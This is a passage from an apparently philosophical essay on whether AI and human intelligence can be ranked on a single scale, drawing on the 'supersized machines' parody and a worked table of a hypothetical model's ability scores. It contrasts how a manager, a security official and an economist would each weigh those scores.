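Their reply seems right, so mathematics does not rule out an overall ranking of intelligence. But they do not defend any particular rule, and they think the right one may differ from concept to concept. Someone still has to decide, without help from either theorem, whether eight hours are worth ten points.

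### Machines larger than people

Size has many dimensions too, yet people compare sizes all the time. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) use this to parody arguments that superhuman AI is impossible in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, published on April Fools' Day. They offer seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. In one, "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, volume, weight, or even the logarithm of a person's girth multiplied by the square of their height. There are infinitely many such measures, so any future machine will supposedly be larger than people on some and smaller on others. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts already exceed human size in "narrow dimensions".

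The parody is an effective reply to Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A container ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any person, so it is larger by every reasonable formula for size. Similarly, a machine far ahead of people on every mental ability would be more intelligent, however those abilities were weighted.

The usual definitions of superhuman AI are mostly of this kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. They also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Good's definition requires dominance and Bostrom's comes close to it, so neither needs a single scale.

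The parody also exposes a gap in the argument that machines will always be behind on something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. They may be right, but this prediction about machines doesn't follow from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions. Suppose that machines and people vary equally on ten unrelated abilities, and that machines average one standard deviation better on each. A randomly chosen machine would beat a randomly chosen person on all ten only about 6% of the time. With an advantage of two standard deviations the figure is 44%, and with three it is 84%. A large enough lead on every ability can therefore outweigh a difference in profile. But a machine five standard deviations ahead on nine abilities and two behind on the tenth would still rarely win on all ten.

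The parody does not help with close or mixed cases. If one city has more people and another covers more land, we cannot say which is larger until we specify whether we mean population or area. Current AI models are a mixed case. In the study that put groups of people on the Epoch scale, the best models were ahead of every group in scientific knowledge but behind experts on visual puzzles.

Size is also easier to define than intelligence. An object that is twice as long, wide and tall has eight times the volume, so measures of size tend to agree. People mostly agree on what to leave out, too. A person has more hair than a container ship, but nobody would count hair as a dimension of size. It is much less clear what to leave out of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention grasping objects with five fingers, understanding speech and responding to emotional cues, all of which take complex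 processing. A critic who wanted to deny that a machine was ahead on everything could usually add another ability to the list.

This problem affects the term "human-level" most. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that AI may never pass through a stage where it resembles a typical person. They deny that intelligence has a point that every AI must pass on the way up. A single scale would have one, just as a mountain has a three-quarter mark that every climber must pass by some route.

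Even so, the human level can still be partly defined. Suppose a series of AI models passes a typical person in programming in 2024 and in visual reasoning in 2028, and stays ahead afterwards. Every weighted average of the two abilities then puts the person ahead before 2024 and the models ahead after 2028, so the choice of weights can move the date at which AI reaches human level only within those four years. If the models never caught up on a third ability, they would never reach human level under some weightings.

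Garfinkel and colleagues also joke that no machine could be larger than humans, because people can reach any size by standing on chairs or on one another's shoulders, and groups have reached 12 metres. The height people could reach with unlimited help is little evidence of whether a particular person is larger than a particular machine. Hassabis's defence of human generality has a similar problem, because what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory is little evidence of whether a machine is more capable than the person with that brain.

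### One profile and three verdicts

The linguist Galit Sassoon, whose work D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss, holds that ordinary language uses different rules for different words. She says a healthy person meets the standard on every dimension of health, while a sick person is sick in at least one respect. An intelligent person meets the standard on enough dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that such rules work for comparisons. If we counted the standards people met, two people who met the same ones would count as equally intelligent, even if one scored higher on everything. But choosing the rule to suit the question is a good way to assess AI.

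Suppose a company tests two versions of an AI model, on a scale where 100 is the level of a competent professional.

| Ability | Last year's model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 110 | 130 |
| Programming | 120 | 160 |
| Finding security flaws | 130 | 190 |
| Reading images | 80 | 90 |
| Keeping track of a project for weeks | 20 | 30 |
| **Average** | **92** | **120** |

A manager wants to know whether the new model can replace an engineer whose job requires all five abilities at a level of 100. The relevant figure is the model's lowest score, 30, so the model cannot replace the engineer. But if a colleague could keep track of the project and check the images, the model might do the rest of the work.

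A security official who wants to know whether the model is dangerous would do better to rate each harmful task by the model's lowest score among the abilities it requires, and then take the highest of those ratings. An average would be misleading, because being poor at reading images does not make a model less able to break into a bank's computers. The model's highest score, 190, is more relevant, but a model could be superhuman at chess without threatening anyone, and most harmful tasks require several abilities. Breaking into a computer network might require finding flaws (190) and programming (160), so its rating would be 160. A fraud that takes weeks might require writing (130) and keeping track of a project (30), so its rating would be 30. The model's overall danger rating is then 160, well above the level of a competent professional. If a criminal kept track of the fraud himself, the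 rating for that task would rise to 130, so an assessment also has to consider who might use the model.

An economist who wants to know how fast AI is improving can use the average, which has risen from 92 to 120. The average includes all the results, so a change in one ability cannot dominate it as easily as it can the highest or lowest score.

On the same profile, the model therefore cannot replace an engineer, is more dangerous than a competent professional, and is above the professional level on average. These verdicts are compatible because they are answers to different questions. They can also change separately. If the next version improved only at reading images, from 90 to 140, its average would rise by 10 points and the other two verdicts would stay the same. If it instead reached 100 at both reading images and keeping track of projects, its average would rise by 16 points, only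 6 more than in the first case, but it could now replace the engineer.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept all of this, since they say that general intelligence is "always relative to the range of goals and environments of interest". The manager's answer is not arbitrary, because the engineer's job determines which abilities matter to the manager. But the answer applies only to that job, so it would be a mistake to report 30, 160 or 120 as the model's intelligence.

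The economist has the least guidance about weights, because no particular job or harm determines them. But every ability in the table improved by 10 to 60 points, so any weighted average would have risen by an amount in that range. The economist can be confident that the models improved on these tests whatever the weights, but the figure of 28 points depends on the weights chosen.
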